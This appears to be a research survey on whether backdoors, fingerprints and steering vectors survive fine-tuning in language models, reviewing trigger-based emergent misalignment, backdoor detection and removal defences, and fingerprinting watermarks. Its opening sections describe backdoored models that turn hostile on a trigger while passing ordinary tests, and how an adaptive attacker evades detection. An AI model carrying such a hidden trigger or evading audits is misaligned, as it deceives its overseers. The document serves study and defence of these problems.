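A backdoor triggered by formatting can produce behaviour that goes far beyond its training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes a case from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025). GPT-4.1 was trained on innocuous personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. In normal use, the model still identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt used the format, the model took on the Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects too.

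Dubiński and colleagues produced a similar effect using a topic as the trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were harmful. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. Its advice on making quick money was misaligned 4.3% of the time when the question added "in the maritime industry" and never otherwise.

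Their test of later training used a different dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it misaligned in general, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000, about 0.1% of answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data.

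The result supports Dubiński and colleagues' conclusion that a model can pass standard tests and still have a hidden problem. But the backdoor retained almost none of its effect. In related GPT-4o models trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code, the Python prompt produced misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. If the sequentially trained model started near that level, its retention was below 0.02. The cue was also a format rather than a topic, so the experiment doesn't show how long a backdoor triggered by the fish topic would have lasted.

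A trigger that looks meaningful may not work through its meaning. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on harmful advice, with an instruction to put each answer between a start tag and an end tag. The model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, 11.2% with a close paraphrase, 10.0% with a vaguer one, and less than 0.2% with no instruction. Rewording the instruction therefore roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to meaning rather than syntax.

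Both paraphrases still named the two tags, which weakens the evidence. In a second experiment, the trigger was a phrase about something looking like a duck, and every variation that also worked contained the word "duck". A model that matched a few distinctive tokens could produce either result.

A better test keeps most of the words and reverses the meaning. Dubiński and colleagues ran one while studying inoculation prompting, a defence that adds an instruction to the bad training examples so that the model attributes the behaviour to the instruction. One such instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the inoculated models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), but they did so almost every time when the training instruction was the system prompt. They also identified as Hitler at substantial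 rates when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and with some seemingly unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

A representation of role-playing might respond to both an instruction and its negation, so the opposite prompt alone doesn't prove that the models were matching words. The results on unrelated prompts make word matching a more likely explanation. Results also varied widely between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never identified as Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

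The source of the training answers affects how broad the trigger becomes. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculating instruction. When GPT-4.1 itself had written the answers, the exact instruction later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, and benign or opposite versions of it produced none. When another model had written them, the rate for the exact instruction was 21.6%. Because the same instruction can become a narrow or a broad trigger, researchers must test the trained model before calling its trigger "semantic".

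### Searching for suspicious tokens

Some defences try to identify the trigger, which is easiest when the defender has the fine-tuning data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a case in which an AI agent inspected 12,000 training examples and identified the exact tag that switched a model to harmful answers. About half of the examples contained the tag, which must have made it easier to find.

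Without the data, the defender has to search an enormous number of possible trigger phrases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reviews earlier attempts. In one competition, a gradient-based search reached a recall of about 0.16, no better than a baseline that sampled random sentences. A much stronger recent method runs the suspect model under 510 text-generation settings and looks for tokens that draw an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. It detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives.

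Khilar's own method never runs the suspect. It needs the suspect's weights, those of the base model, and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. Subtracting the base weights from the suspect's leaves the changes that fine-tuning made. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token, and then standardises the result:

*z*(*t*) = [ score(*t*) − average clean score(*t*) ] / standard deviation of clean scores(*t*)

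The token with the highest *z* is the suspect. Standardising is essential because most of the raw score reflects the base model rather than a backdoor. For example, the raw rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. But when Khilar simulated an attacker who knew the method, recovery fell to zero while the backdoor kept working perfectly. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than its mechanism, since restoring every weight it had examined to the base model's value left the attack success rate at 97%.

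Methods like this depend on the trigger being a string. If the trigger is a topic like seafaring, no single token identifies it, although words such as "fishing" and "maritime" might rise in the ranking together. A situation such as being audited would be even harder to identify.

### Acting on hidden states

In principle, defences that work on hidden states need not depend on the trigger's wording. BEEAR is based on Zeng and colleagues' observation that very different triggers shifted a model's hidden states in a fairly uniform way. If so, a defender can search for that shift instead of the trigger phrase.

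The defender supplies harmful requests with safe answers, a sample of the unwanted behaviour, and some ordinary conversations. For jailbreaking backdoors, the sample was only the word "Sure" as the start of an answer. BEEAR then alternates between two steps. The first keeps the weights fixed and finds one shift δ that pushes the model towards unwanted answers on all the requests:

δ* = argmin over δ of the average of [ *L*(unwanted answer, with δ) − *L*(safe answer, with δ) ]

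*L* is the usual training loss, which is low when the model finds an answer probable. The second step keeps the shift fixed and changes the weights θ so that the model answers safely in spite of it:

θ* = argmin over θ of { average *L*(safe answer, with δ*) + average *L*(ordinary answer, without δ) }

Zeng and colleagues applied the shift to the last five tokens of the prompt at the ninth of 32 layers. That depth is plausible because Khilar cites a finding that a model finishes representing a trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers.

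Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Triggers that had worked on 47% to 99% of test prompts worked on fewer than 10% afterwards. In a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, the 2024 string produced vulnerable code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none after it. For that model, however, the researchers took their examples of unwanted code from the backdoor's own dataset. A real defender would have to guess what kind of bad behaviour to look for, and the researchers acknowledge that BEEAR may work poorly if the guess is far off.

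They also compared BEEAR with searching for harmful tokens and then training against those found. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4, for two Llama-2 models with a 12-token trigger. The trigger goes at the end of the prompt for one model and at the start for the other. The token search always placed its tokens at the end.

| Defence | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start | Hours of computation |
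|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 76.7% | – |
| Search for 3 tokens | 55.0% | 78.3% | 10.1–11.4 |
| Search for 12 tokens | 3.3% | 71.7% | 20.8–22.7 |
| BEEAR | 4.2% | 7.5% | 0.1 |

The token search matched BEEAR only when given the trigger's exact length and position, and it took about 200 times as long. This is good evidence that the hidden states are a better place to intervene when the trigger is unknown. But the triggers in all eight models were strings, ranging from two tokens to a paragraph. BEEAR should also work against a topic trigger if the topic produces the same kind of shift in the hidden states, but these experiments don't test that.

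A shared shift doesn't make the trigger easy to find. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that knowing the direction associated with an attack's goal did not help recover the trigger. A backdoor that suppressed refusal also seemed unrelated to the model's own direction for not refusing, so a defender probably can't just protect the ordinary refusal direction. BEEAR avoids this problem by searching for a new shift in each suspect model.

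CROW requires even less knowledge. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observed that a trigger makes a backdoored model's hidden states change erratically from one layer to the next, while a clean model's change smoothly. They fine-tune the suspect with a penalty on abrupt changes:

*L* = *L*_task + α · average over layers of [ 1 − cos(*h*^(l), *h*^(l−1)) ]

Min and colleagues compute the penalty on inputs perturbed slightly to make the layers disagree more. The defender needs about 100 clean examples, but does not need the trigger, a clean reference model or a sample of the bad behaviour. Attack success mostly fell below 5%, with exceptions of up to 25%. They did not test attackers who design a backdoor to evade the penalty. A backdoor triggered by a topic might also evade it by accident, since a model that processes text about fishing uses its ordinary representations, and these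 may change quite smoothly between layers.

Probes could detect triggered prompts without changing the model. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Gaperon, a family of models whose developers deliberately included backdoors in pretraining. In that study, many features extracted from the hidden states identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But selecting those features requires a set of triggered prompts, so such a probe is most useful once someone has found the trigger.

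### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

Experiments by Bouger and colleagues suggest a way to deal with a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. They used six models with up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The behaviours were switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and printing one of two fixed sentences. The researchers then trained each model to ignore a single trigger, using 20 updates on text, 1% of which contained that trigger.

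Removing one backdoor often removed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German, or for either kind of lettering, also suppressed the switch to French. The same amount of training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, as the toy model predicts for strings that never appear in the new data. (Owners who build fingerprints like backdoors rely on the same persistence.) A defender could therefore plant a backdoor, remove it, and hope that this also removes any unknown ones.

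To explain which backdoors fall together, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes that two removals *i* and *j* made inside the model:

distance(*i*, *j*) = Σ over components *c* of | *d*_i(*c*) − *d*_j(*c*) |

*d*_i(*c*) is the average change that removal *i* causes in the output of component *c* on prompts that contain the trigger of interest. Removal tended to carry over when the distance was small.

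The fixed sentences were the exception, as the triggers for "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. All the triggers were arbitrary strings, so the difference must come from the behaviours. The behaviour most closely tied to particular words lasted best, while broader ones, such as changing the language, were lost more easily.

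This counts against a simple version of the general claim. Bouger and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Gaperon, which found that language-switching triggers mostly activate the same attention heads that the model normally uses to choose its output language. A backdoor that relies on a model's ordinary components may be vulnerable to any training that adjusts them, as Palit and colleagues' work on factual recall would suggest.

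### Whether the repair lasts

Later fine-tuning could damage a defence against backdoors. The main experiments on BEEAR and CROW stop once the researchers have repaired the model, so it is unknown whether either repair would last. BEEAR looks more vulnerable because it teaches the model to answer safely despite a shift in its hidden states. The model has to learn a new way of turning those states into answers, which harmless fine-tuning could break as it breaks ordinary refusals.

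A fair test would take the repaired model and a copy that never had a backdoor, fine-tune both on the same harmless data, and then give both harmful requests with and without the trigger. Without the clean copy, an experimenter could mistake an ordinary loss of refusal from fine-tuning for the return of the backdoor.

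## Fingerprints: fixed phrases, semantic domains and natural traces

The owner of a fingerprint wants a hidden behaviour that survives further training, which is what defenders against backdoors fear. Xu and colleagues recount a case of the kind of copying that fingerprints are meant to expose. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V built it from another group's open model without giving credit, then withdrew it after public criticism. Someone who copies a model may well fine-tune it and offer it only through an online service, so the owner can send prompts and read the replies but cannot inspect the weights.

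Xu and colleagues say a fingerprint should survive such changes, leave the model's abilities intact, be hard for a copier to notice, and never appear in unrelated models. These aims conflict because a stronger fingerprint is usually easier to detect but damages the model's answers more.

### Fixed queries and fixed keys

Benign backdoors used as fingerprints are also called query-key fingerprints, with the secret prompt as the query and the predetermined reply as the key. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) uses two such methods as baselines. Instructional Fingerprinting has eight queries, each a jumble of characters from several scripts, which all share one short key. Scalable Fingerprinting has up to 1,024 ordinary questions, each with a slightly unusual answer, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany.

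Both fingerprints worked every time in the three unmodified models. Gloaguen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two general question-and-answer datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and on mathematics problems. The table gives the share of five detection runs that found the fingerprint afterwards. The first figure in each cell is for LoRA and the second for fine-tuning all the weights.

| Method and model | Alpaca | Dolly | Mathematics |
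|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Instructional, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.2 |
| Instructional, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Scalable, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.0 |
| Scalable, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Scalable, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

Gloaguen and colleagues blame memorisation and exact matching. A reply counts only if it reproduces the key exactly, so a small change to the model can disable the fingerprint. This is especially severe in their version of Scalable Fingerprinting, where a key can be several sentences long. Suppose that after fine-tuning, each token of a 100-token key still has a 99% chance of coming out right, given the tokens before it. The whole key then appears only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. The detection rule requires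 at least

√(−(1024/2) · ln 0.001) + 1024/3 ≈ 401

exact matches out of 1,024, or 39%, because it allows for an unrelated model matching a third of the keys. A model that had changed this little would therefore fail the test.

Much of this weakness is unrelated to retention. In the two larger models, Scalable Fingerprinting failed every time a system prompt told the unmodified model to acknowledge the user's question before answering.

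Instructional Fingerprinting has a short key and needs only one match in eight, so its failures can't be due to long replies. One possible cause is that fine-tuning changes how a model begins its answers, as Qi and colleagues found for refusals. The key starts with a set phrase, and a model that has learned to open differently may never produce the rest.

### A watermark that appears only in French

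The new method replaces both the query and the key. The query can be any prompt from a chosen domain, which was French in the main experiments. The key is a watermark, a slight bias in the choice of tokens that a detector can measure over many replies.

The watermark is a standard one called red-green. Before each new token, a secret number and the previous token together determine a pseudo-random split of the vocabulary into 25% green tokens and 75% red ones. The watermark then adds δ to the score of every green token before softmax. If the green tokens had a total probability of *g*, they now have

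*g*′ = *g*e^δ / (*g*e^δ + 1 − *g*)

Gloaguen and colleagues set δ to 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55. A total of 0.25 becomes 0.95.

Watermarks usually come from extra code that runs while the model writes, and anyone with the weights could leave that code out. The owner therefore trains the watermark into the weights. A frozen copy of the original model serves as the teacher, and the new model learns from two losses:

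*L*_French = Σ_t KL( watermarked *p*_original(· | *x*_<t) ‖ *p*_new(· | *x*_<t) )

*L*_other = Σ_t Σ_v max( 0, *p*_new(*v* | *x*_<t) − *p*_original(*v* | *x*_<t) )

The French loss pulls the new model towards the watermarked predictions on French text. On other text, the other loss penalises any token that is more probable than it was in the original model. Probabilities add up to one, so if one token becomes less probable, another must become more probable. This loss therefore reaches zero only when the two models agree completely. Training minimises *L*_French + λ*L*_other, where λ sets the balance.

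### How many replies it takes

To check a suspect model, the owner sends it 1,000 French prompts, cuts each reply off at 200 tokens and counts the green ones. Without the watermark, about a quarter should be green. If the observed share is *ĝ* among *n* tokens, the test statistic is

*z* = (*ĝ* − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*)

Gloaguen and colleagues accept a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which requires a *z* of about 3.1. The table shows how *z* grows with the number of full-length replies.

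| Share of green tokens | 1 reply | 100 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.5% | 0.16 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 26% | 0.33 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 16.3 | 51.6 |

An excess of half a percentage point is too small to detect in one reply, but about 360 replies are enough. These figures ignore two corrections in the paper. The paper's detector counts each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens only once, since repeating a phrase adds no new evidence, and it adjusts the variance slightly. Because of the first correction, the owner would need more replies than the simple formula suggests.

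### Detection after fine-tuning

In all three models, the detector found the French watermark in every run after every kind of fine-tuning. This included LoRA and full fine-tuning on real French conversations, which should be the hardest case because the new data come from the fingerprint's domain. Fine-tuning on French weakened the signal in each reply, but 100 replies were still enough to detect the watermark in Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark also survived quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and pruning, which sets some of them to zero. Both baselines failed in all three models when pruning removed half of the weights.

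These results show that the new fingerprint is far more useful to an owner, but they don't show higher retention. If 60% of tokens were green before fine-tuning (an invented figure) and 25.5% afterwards, the excess over chance would have fallen from 35 points to 0.5, a retention of 0.014. The test would still succeed with 1,000 full-length replies. Scalable Fingerprinting could keep 38% of its keys yet still score zero. A fair test of retention would compare the green excess, or the share of matching keys, before and after training.

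### Whether the meaning of the trigger matters

French is a doubtful example of a meaning-based trigger, since a model can recognise it from a few common words. The watermark depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, which are purely surface features.

The method also works with topics. Gloaguen and colleagues implanted a watermark for health-related text in a base version of Qwen2.5-3B, then trained the model on Alpaca to follow instructions. They could still detect the watermark every time with 1,000 health questions. This is better evidence for a trigger based on meaning, although it comes from one model and one pass through the data. A watermark for mathematics did not appear in the model's answers about code, medicine or general questions, so a model can learn fairly specific domains.

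However, the trigger doesn't have to mean anything. In another experiment, a single special token switched on the watermark in Llama-3.2-1B. The detector caught over 95% of the watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the model wrote almost no watermarked text without the token. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't report fine-tuning this model further. Applying the same further training to this model and a topic-triggered one would test the general claim directly, because the two would differ only in their triggers.

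Scalable Fingerprinting provides some evidence against the importance of meaning. Its queries are ordinary questions that any competent model understands, yet it did no better than Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses jumbled characters. Meaningful queries are harder for a copier to notice, but they evidently didn't protect the link between a query and its fixed reply.

A broad domain gives the owner thousands of possible queries, so weak evidence can accumulate, but breadth also seems to make a watermark less durable. When Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked everything Qwen2.5-3B wrote instead of only its French, the watermark became much harder to detect after fine-tuning on data that was not in French, which they call surprising. The toy model of backdoors suggests that this may happen because unwatermarked English text directly contradicts a watermark covering English, so training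 on that text counteracts the watermark and may weaken it in French too. A French-only watermark is already consistent with the English data, so training is less likely to change it.

The comparison suggests that a fingerprint lasts longer when later training rarely covers the situations in which it appears. It isn't perfectly controlled, since the full watermark had a different mix of training data and no second loss. Confining a fingerprint to such situations is nearly the opposite of tying a property to representations that the model uses for everything.

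### What the watermark costs French speakers

A watermark with δ = 4 can make a model choose poor words. Suppose the model is almost certain of the next token, which is red, and the green tokens have a combined probability of 1%. The watermark raises that probability to 36%, so the model would write an unlikely word more than a third of the time.

Gloaguen and colleagues reported only a small loss of accuracy on French benchmarks, though an AI judge's rating of the larger Llama model's French answers fell from 6.90 to 4.82 out of 10. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) reproduced this model in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* and found much greater damage in its responses to 500 creative-writing prompts in French. Two of these researchers had earlier helped create Scalable Fingerprinting, one of the baselines that failed.

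| Llama-3.1-8B in French | Original model | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mean token entropy | 2.15 | 3.08 |
| Perplexity | 4.63 | 28.27 |
| Judge's score out of 10 | 7.76 | 3.73 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case a larger Qwen model. The rise from 4.63 to 28.27 means that the typical probability of a token fell from about 22% to 3.5%. Hwang and colleagues also found that Gloaguen and colleagues had mislabelled mean token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its own next token, as perplexity. Entropy rose much less than perplexity, and multiple-choice accuracy barely fell, so the original evaluation understated the watermark's effect.

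Weakening the watermark doesn't solve the problem. Hwang and colleagues required a *z* above 4 in the worst of several conditions, which included pruning and fine-tuning on French conversations. The watermark met this threshold with δ = 2 but still more than doubled perplexity, and it missed the threshold with δ = 1.

Their alternative is a near-tie restriction, which boosts a green token only if the model already considers it nearly as good as its favourite. If ℓ(*v*) is a token's score before softmax and *v*\* is the token with the highest score, the boosted tokens are the green ones with

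ℓ(*v*\*) − ℓ(*v*) < τ

With τ = 1, for example, a token must be at least 37% as probable as the top token. When the model is almost certain of a red token, no green token qualifies and the model's choice stays the same. Hwang and colleagues set τ from the usual gap between the top two tokens on the training data.

A restricted watermark leaves less evidence in each reply, but the owner can collect many replies. The detector also runs the original model over the suspect's text and ignores positions where the top two tokens were far apart. In two of the settings with the best trade-offs for Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 1.02 and 1.04 times that of the original model, compared with about 6 times for the unrestricted watermark. When randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability were boosted instead, perplexity was 1.11 and 1.25 times the original, so the benefit comes partly from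 choosing plausible tokens and not only from boosting fewer.

Across four models, near-tie watermarks consistently gave better text than the alternatives at the same level of worst-case detectability. The trigger was still French text, so the whole improvement came from redesigning the token signal.

### Natural replies to altered images

*SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) applies a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The owner alters an ordinary photograph and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The photograph looks almost the same, but the model's description of it carries a watermark. An optimiser adjusts the pixels to make green tokens more probable while keeping the reply close to a normal description. It also simulates the worst small disturbance to the hidden states, so that the watermark is more likely to survive changes to the model.

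The main competing method, PLA, also alters images, but does so to make the model give a fixed, irrelevant reply, such as "CVPR conference" in response to a picture of a skier. The table gives the share of queries that still identified fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Fine-tuning | PLA | SIF without simulated disturbance | SIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image conversations | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
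| Drawing code | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics with images | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

SIF also did best on the other three fine-tuned versions of LLaVA and on all six of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it identified the model with 43% to 89% of queries. Most of its advantage over PLA remained without the simulated disturbance, except on mathematics. Since both methods use altered photographs as triggers, the difference probably comes from the replies. Zhao, Lou and Zheng argue that further training on normal conversations corrects an irrelevant reply but leaves a sensible one unchanged, which is a good argument for making a fingerprint fit the input's meaning.

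SIF is therefore the clearest supporting case among these fingerprints, but an imperfect one, because the methods also differ in how they count a match. PLA requires a particular phrase or an equivalent, while SIF requires only enough green tokens to exceed a threshold that no unrelated model reached.

The trigger itself depends on surface features rather than meaning. JPEG compression, which leaves the content of a photograph unchanged, reduced SIF's match rate to 0.18, and resizing reduced it to 0.23. PLA's match rate fell to zero in both cases. A fingerprint can therefore survive changes to a model's weights reasonably well but still be fragile when the form of its input changes.

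### A fixed phrase that lasted

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks like a contrary case. It trains a separate network that reads a description of a fingerprint, such as a coded trigger that the model should answer with a user's identity number, and produces a LoRA correction that implants it. A company can then give each customer a differently marked copy without a new training run. Across 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at least 96% of 300 new descriptions produced a working fingerprint.

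Most of the models kept these fingerprints after fine-tuning on Alpaca or on a set of medical conversations, with what Chen and colleagues call nearly perfect resilience. The general claim, however, implies that the fingerprints should be fragile, because both the trigger and the reply are fixed strings. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the method with other fingerprints because, they say, no earlier method generates new ones without training.

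The test for a working fingerprint is also lenient, since it only requires the model's replies to the trigger to become significantly more similar to the target text. A reply with a few wrong words can pass, whereas a model marked with Instructional Fingerprinting would have to reproduce its key exactly. The more lenient test alone could explain some of the apparent difference in durability.

The result still suggests that links between fixed phrases are not inherently short-lived. Fingerprints that tolerate partial damage did well here whether their triggers were French prompts, altered photographs or coded strings, while the two that required exact replies mostly failed. How an owner measures a fingerprint may therefore matter at least as much as what triggers it.

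### Traces that nobody implanted

Models also differ in ways that no one designed. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, asked eight models from different families to answer 799 prompts, then trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each answer. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

One classifier used lexical features, which count words and short sequences of characters. Another used a semantic embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model meant to summarise a text's meaning. A third used behavioural features such as length and layout. Modarres and colleagues then removed surface clues in two ways. For normalisation, they cut words from the beginning and end of each answer and removed formatting, capitalisation and punctuation. For paraphrasing, they used a language model to rewrite the whole answer.

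| Version of the answer | Behavioural | Lexical | Semantic | Semantic, prompt average removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% |
| Normalised | 25.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 69.4% |
| Paraphrased | 48.1% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 75.2% |
| Paraphrased and normalised | 23.1% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 59.4% |

Lexical features beat the ordinary semantic embedding on every version, including the last, where paraphrasing and normalisation should have hurt them most. They also kept slightly more of their advantage over guessing (61% compared with 55%), which suggests that wording is not always the more fragile signal. Signatures made from meaning-level directions inside a model had identified the source better than principal components, but in finished text, words apparently identify it better than meaning does.

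A likely reason is that good answers to the same question mean roughly the same thing. The last column supports this explanation. For each prompt, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted that average from each one. The remainders identified the models better than lexical features did. But this method needs answers to the same prompt from every candidate model, which an investigator with a single suspicious text wouldn't have. The embedding also captures some of the answers' form, since its accuracy fell by 15 points when normalisation changed mostly form.

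The comparison changes across languages. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifiers on answers in English, Chinese or Persian and tested them on answers in one of the other two. They left out lexical features, which depend too heavily on the language and script. They conclude that semantic representations transfer best, but the results clearly support this only when the prompt average is removed from the embedding. That version averaged 53.0% over the six language pairings. The ordinary embedding averaged 30.6%, barely above the 29.6% for behavioural features, and scored lower than those features in three of the six pairings.

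All these tests measure how well a trace survives changes to the text, so they provide little evidence about retention. In a separate experiment that did change the weights, Modarres and colleagues trained LoRA corrections on mathematics and applied them at increasing strength. The stronger the correction, the easier it became to tell the adapted model from its base. Natural traces therefore change with fine-tuning, at least in part.

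They also compared three pairs of teachers and distilled students. A classifier using all the features distinguished teacher from student 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, where guessing would give 50%. These figures don't show whether a student inherits its teacher's trace, because a student can closely resemble its teacher and still be easy to tell apart from it. A test of inheritance would check whether a student resembles its own teacher more than it resembles unrelated models. Unlike some implanted watermarks, natural traces are not designed to survive distillation.

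### Finding a model's ancestor

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, come closer to a test of inheritance, although they look for the base model that supplied a student's starting weights rather than for its teacher. They give each model 250 short prompts to complete, such as "The capital of France is", and read the 20 most favoured next tokens from a hidden state near the end of the network. If *A* and *B* are two models' lists for a prompt, the similarity is

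|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

averaged over all prompts. Two lists that share 10 of their 20 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. To correct for tokens that are common everywhere, TokenPrint also compares answers to mismatched prompts and subtracts that score.

| Relationship between the models | Similarity | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Distilled model and its documented base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
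| Same lineage, different size | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The main test used five of DeepSeek's R1 distillations, whose starting weights came from Qwen and Llama models. For each one, TokenPrint ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true base was always in the top two, so a trace of the original model had survived extensive training on another model's text. But the base ranked first only once. In two cases, an instruction-tuned version of the same base ranked higher. In the other two, the top-ranked models were another R1 distillation and a small model from the next Qwen generation.

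The one success was fairly impressive, because that model descends from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5. Someone guessing from its size and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) would have picked the general version.

Some derived models keep much more of the trace than others. The raw similarity between Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version was 0.81, while its similarity to the R1 distillation was 0.57. For Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distillation, it was only 0.29. Differences between tokenizers make scores from different families hard to compare, but within the Qwen family, distillation changed the trace more than ordinary instruction tuning did.

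It's unclear whether this trace mainly reflects meaning. The prompts call for knowledge, but the score compares exact strings, so two models that word the same answer differently score as less similar. TokenPrint also separated related from unrelated models best at the output, where a model selects particular tokens, and considerably worse in the early and middle layers. This fits a trace in word choice better than one in shared meaning.

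A high similarity score can't prove that someone copied a model. Models that different organisations trained on the same public text dataset, without sharing weights, were at least as similar as a distilled model and its base. In two models from a single developer, also trained on the same data without shared weights, much of the similarity appeared within the first 1% of training, when the models could answer almost none of the factual prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to choose which relationships to investigate further.

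## Steering vectors after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model does not change a steering vector, but a vector that made the original model more polite could have no effect on a fine-tuned copy, or could make it write nonsense.

### Extracting and applying a vector

As with the refusal direction, researchers usually extract a steering vector *v* by taking the average hidden state at a chosen layer over prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtracting the average over contrasting prompts that don't. They then add α*v* to the hidden state at that layer as the model generates text.

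Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, with invented values. Two questions with a request for a rude answer give (3, 0) and (5, 2), and the same questions with a request for a polite answer give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives *v* = (3, 0). The second entry differs between the questions, perhaps because it tracks their subject, but it cancels because both questions appear in both groups. With α = 0.5, adding α*v* to a new hidden state of (2, 4) gives (3.5, 4).

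Steering can be unreliable even when the weights haven't changed. According to Nadaf's summary in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that success depended largely on the dataset and that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many individual inputs. A vector that fails in a fine-tuned model may therefore have worked poorly in the original too, so a fair test needs to measure it in both models.

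### Old vectors and new vectors

Researchers can check a steering vector after fine-tuning in two ways. They can apply the original vector to the fine-tuned model and measure the behaviour, or they can extract a new vector from the fine-tuned model and compare its direction with the original's. Du and colleagues used the second method and found that the refusal direction rotated during fine-tuning.

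In the example above, suppose that fine-tuning changes the extracted vector from (3, 0) to (2.4, 1.8). The two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8. If only movement along the new direction produces rudeness, the old vector keeps 80% of its effect, and the operator can compensate by raising α by 25%. But if fine-tuning has changed the readout, the old vector could have no effect even if the two vectors match perfectly.

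In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a case where the two tests give different results. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through its reasoning and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They ran the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and its R1 distillation on the same reasoning texts and extracted a backtracking vector from each. The vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of 42 degrees. The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

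The representation therefore existed before the behaviour, and training apparently connected the two. This is roughly the reverse of what happens when a model stops refusing harmful requests but still recognises them as harmful. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and Ward and colleagues used a crude measure, counting words like "wait" and "hmm". However, the base model's vector didn't directly make those words more probable, so it seems to represent something more abstract than a preference for certain tokens.

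### Transfer within a model family

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, ran old-vector tests on mathematics. They trained their vectors instead of extracting them from contrasting prompts. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and adjusted one vector per layer, while the model's weights stayed frozen. They then moved each set of vectors from a donor model to a recipient in the same family and calculated

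share = (score with donor's vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

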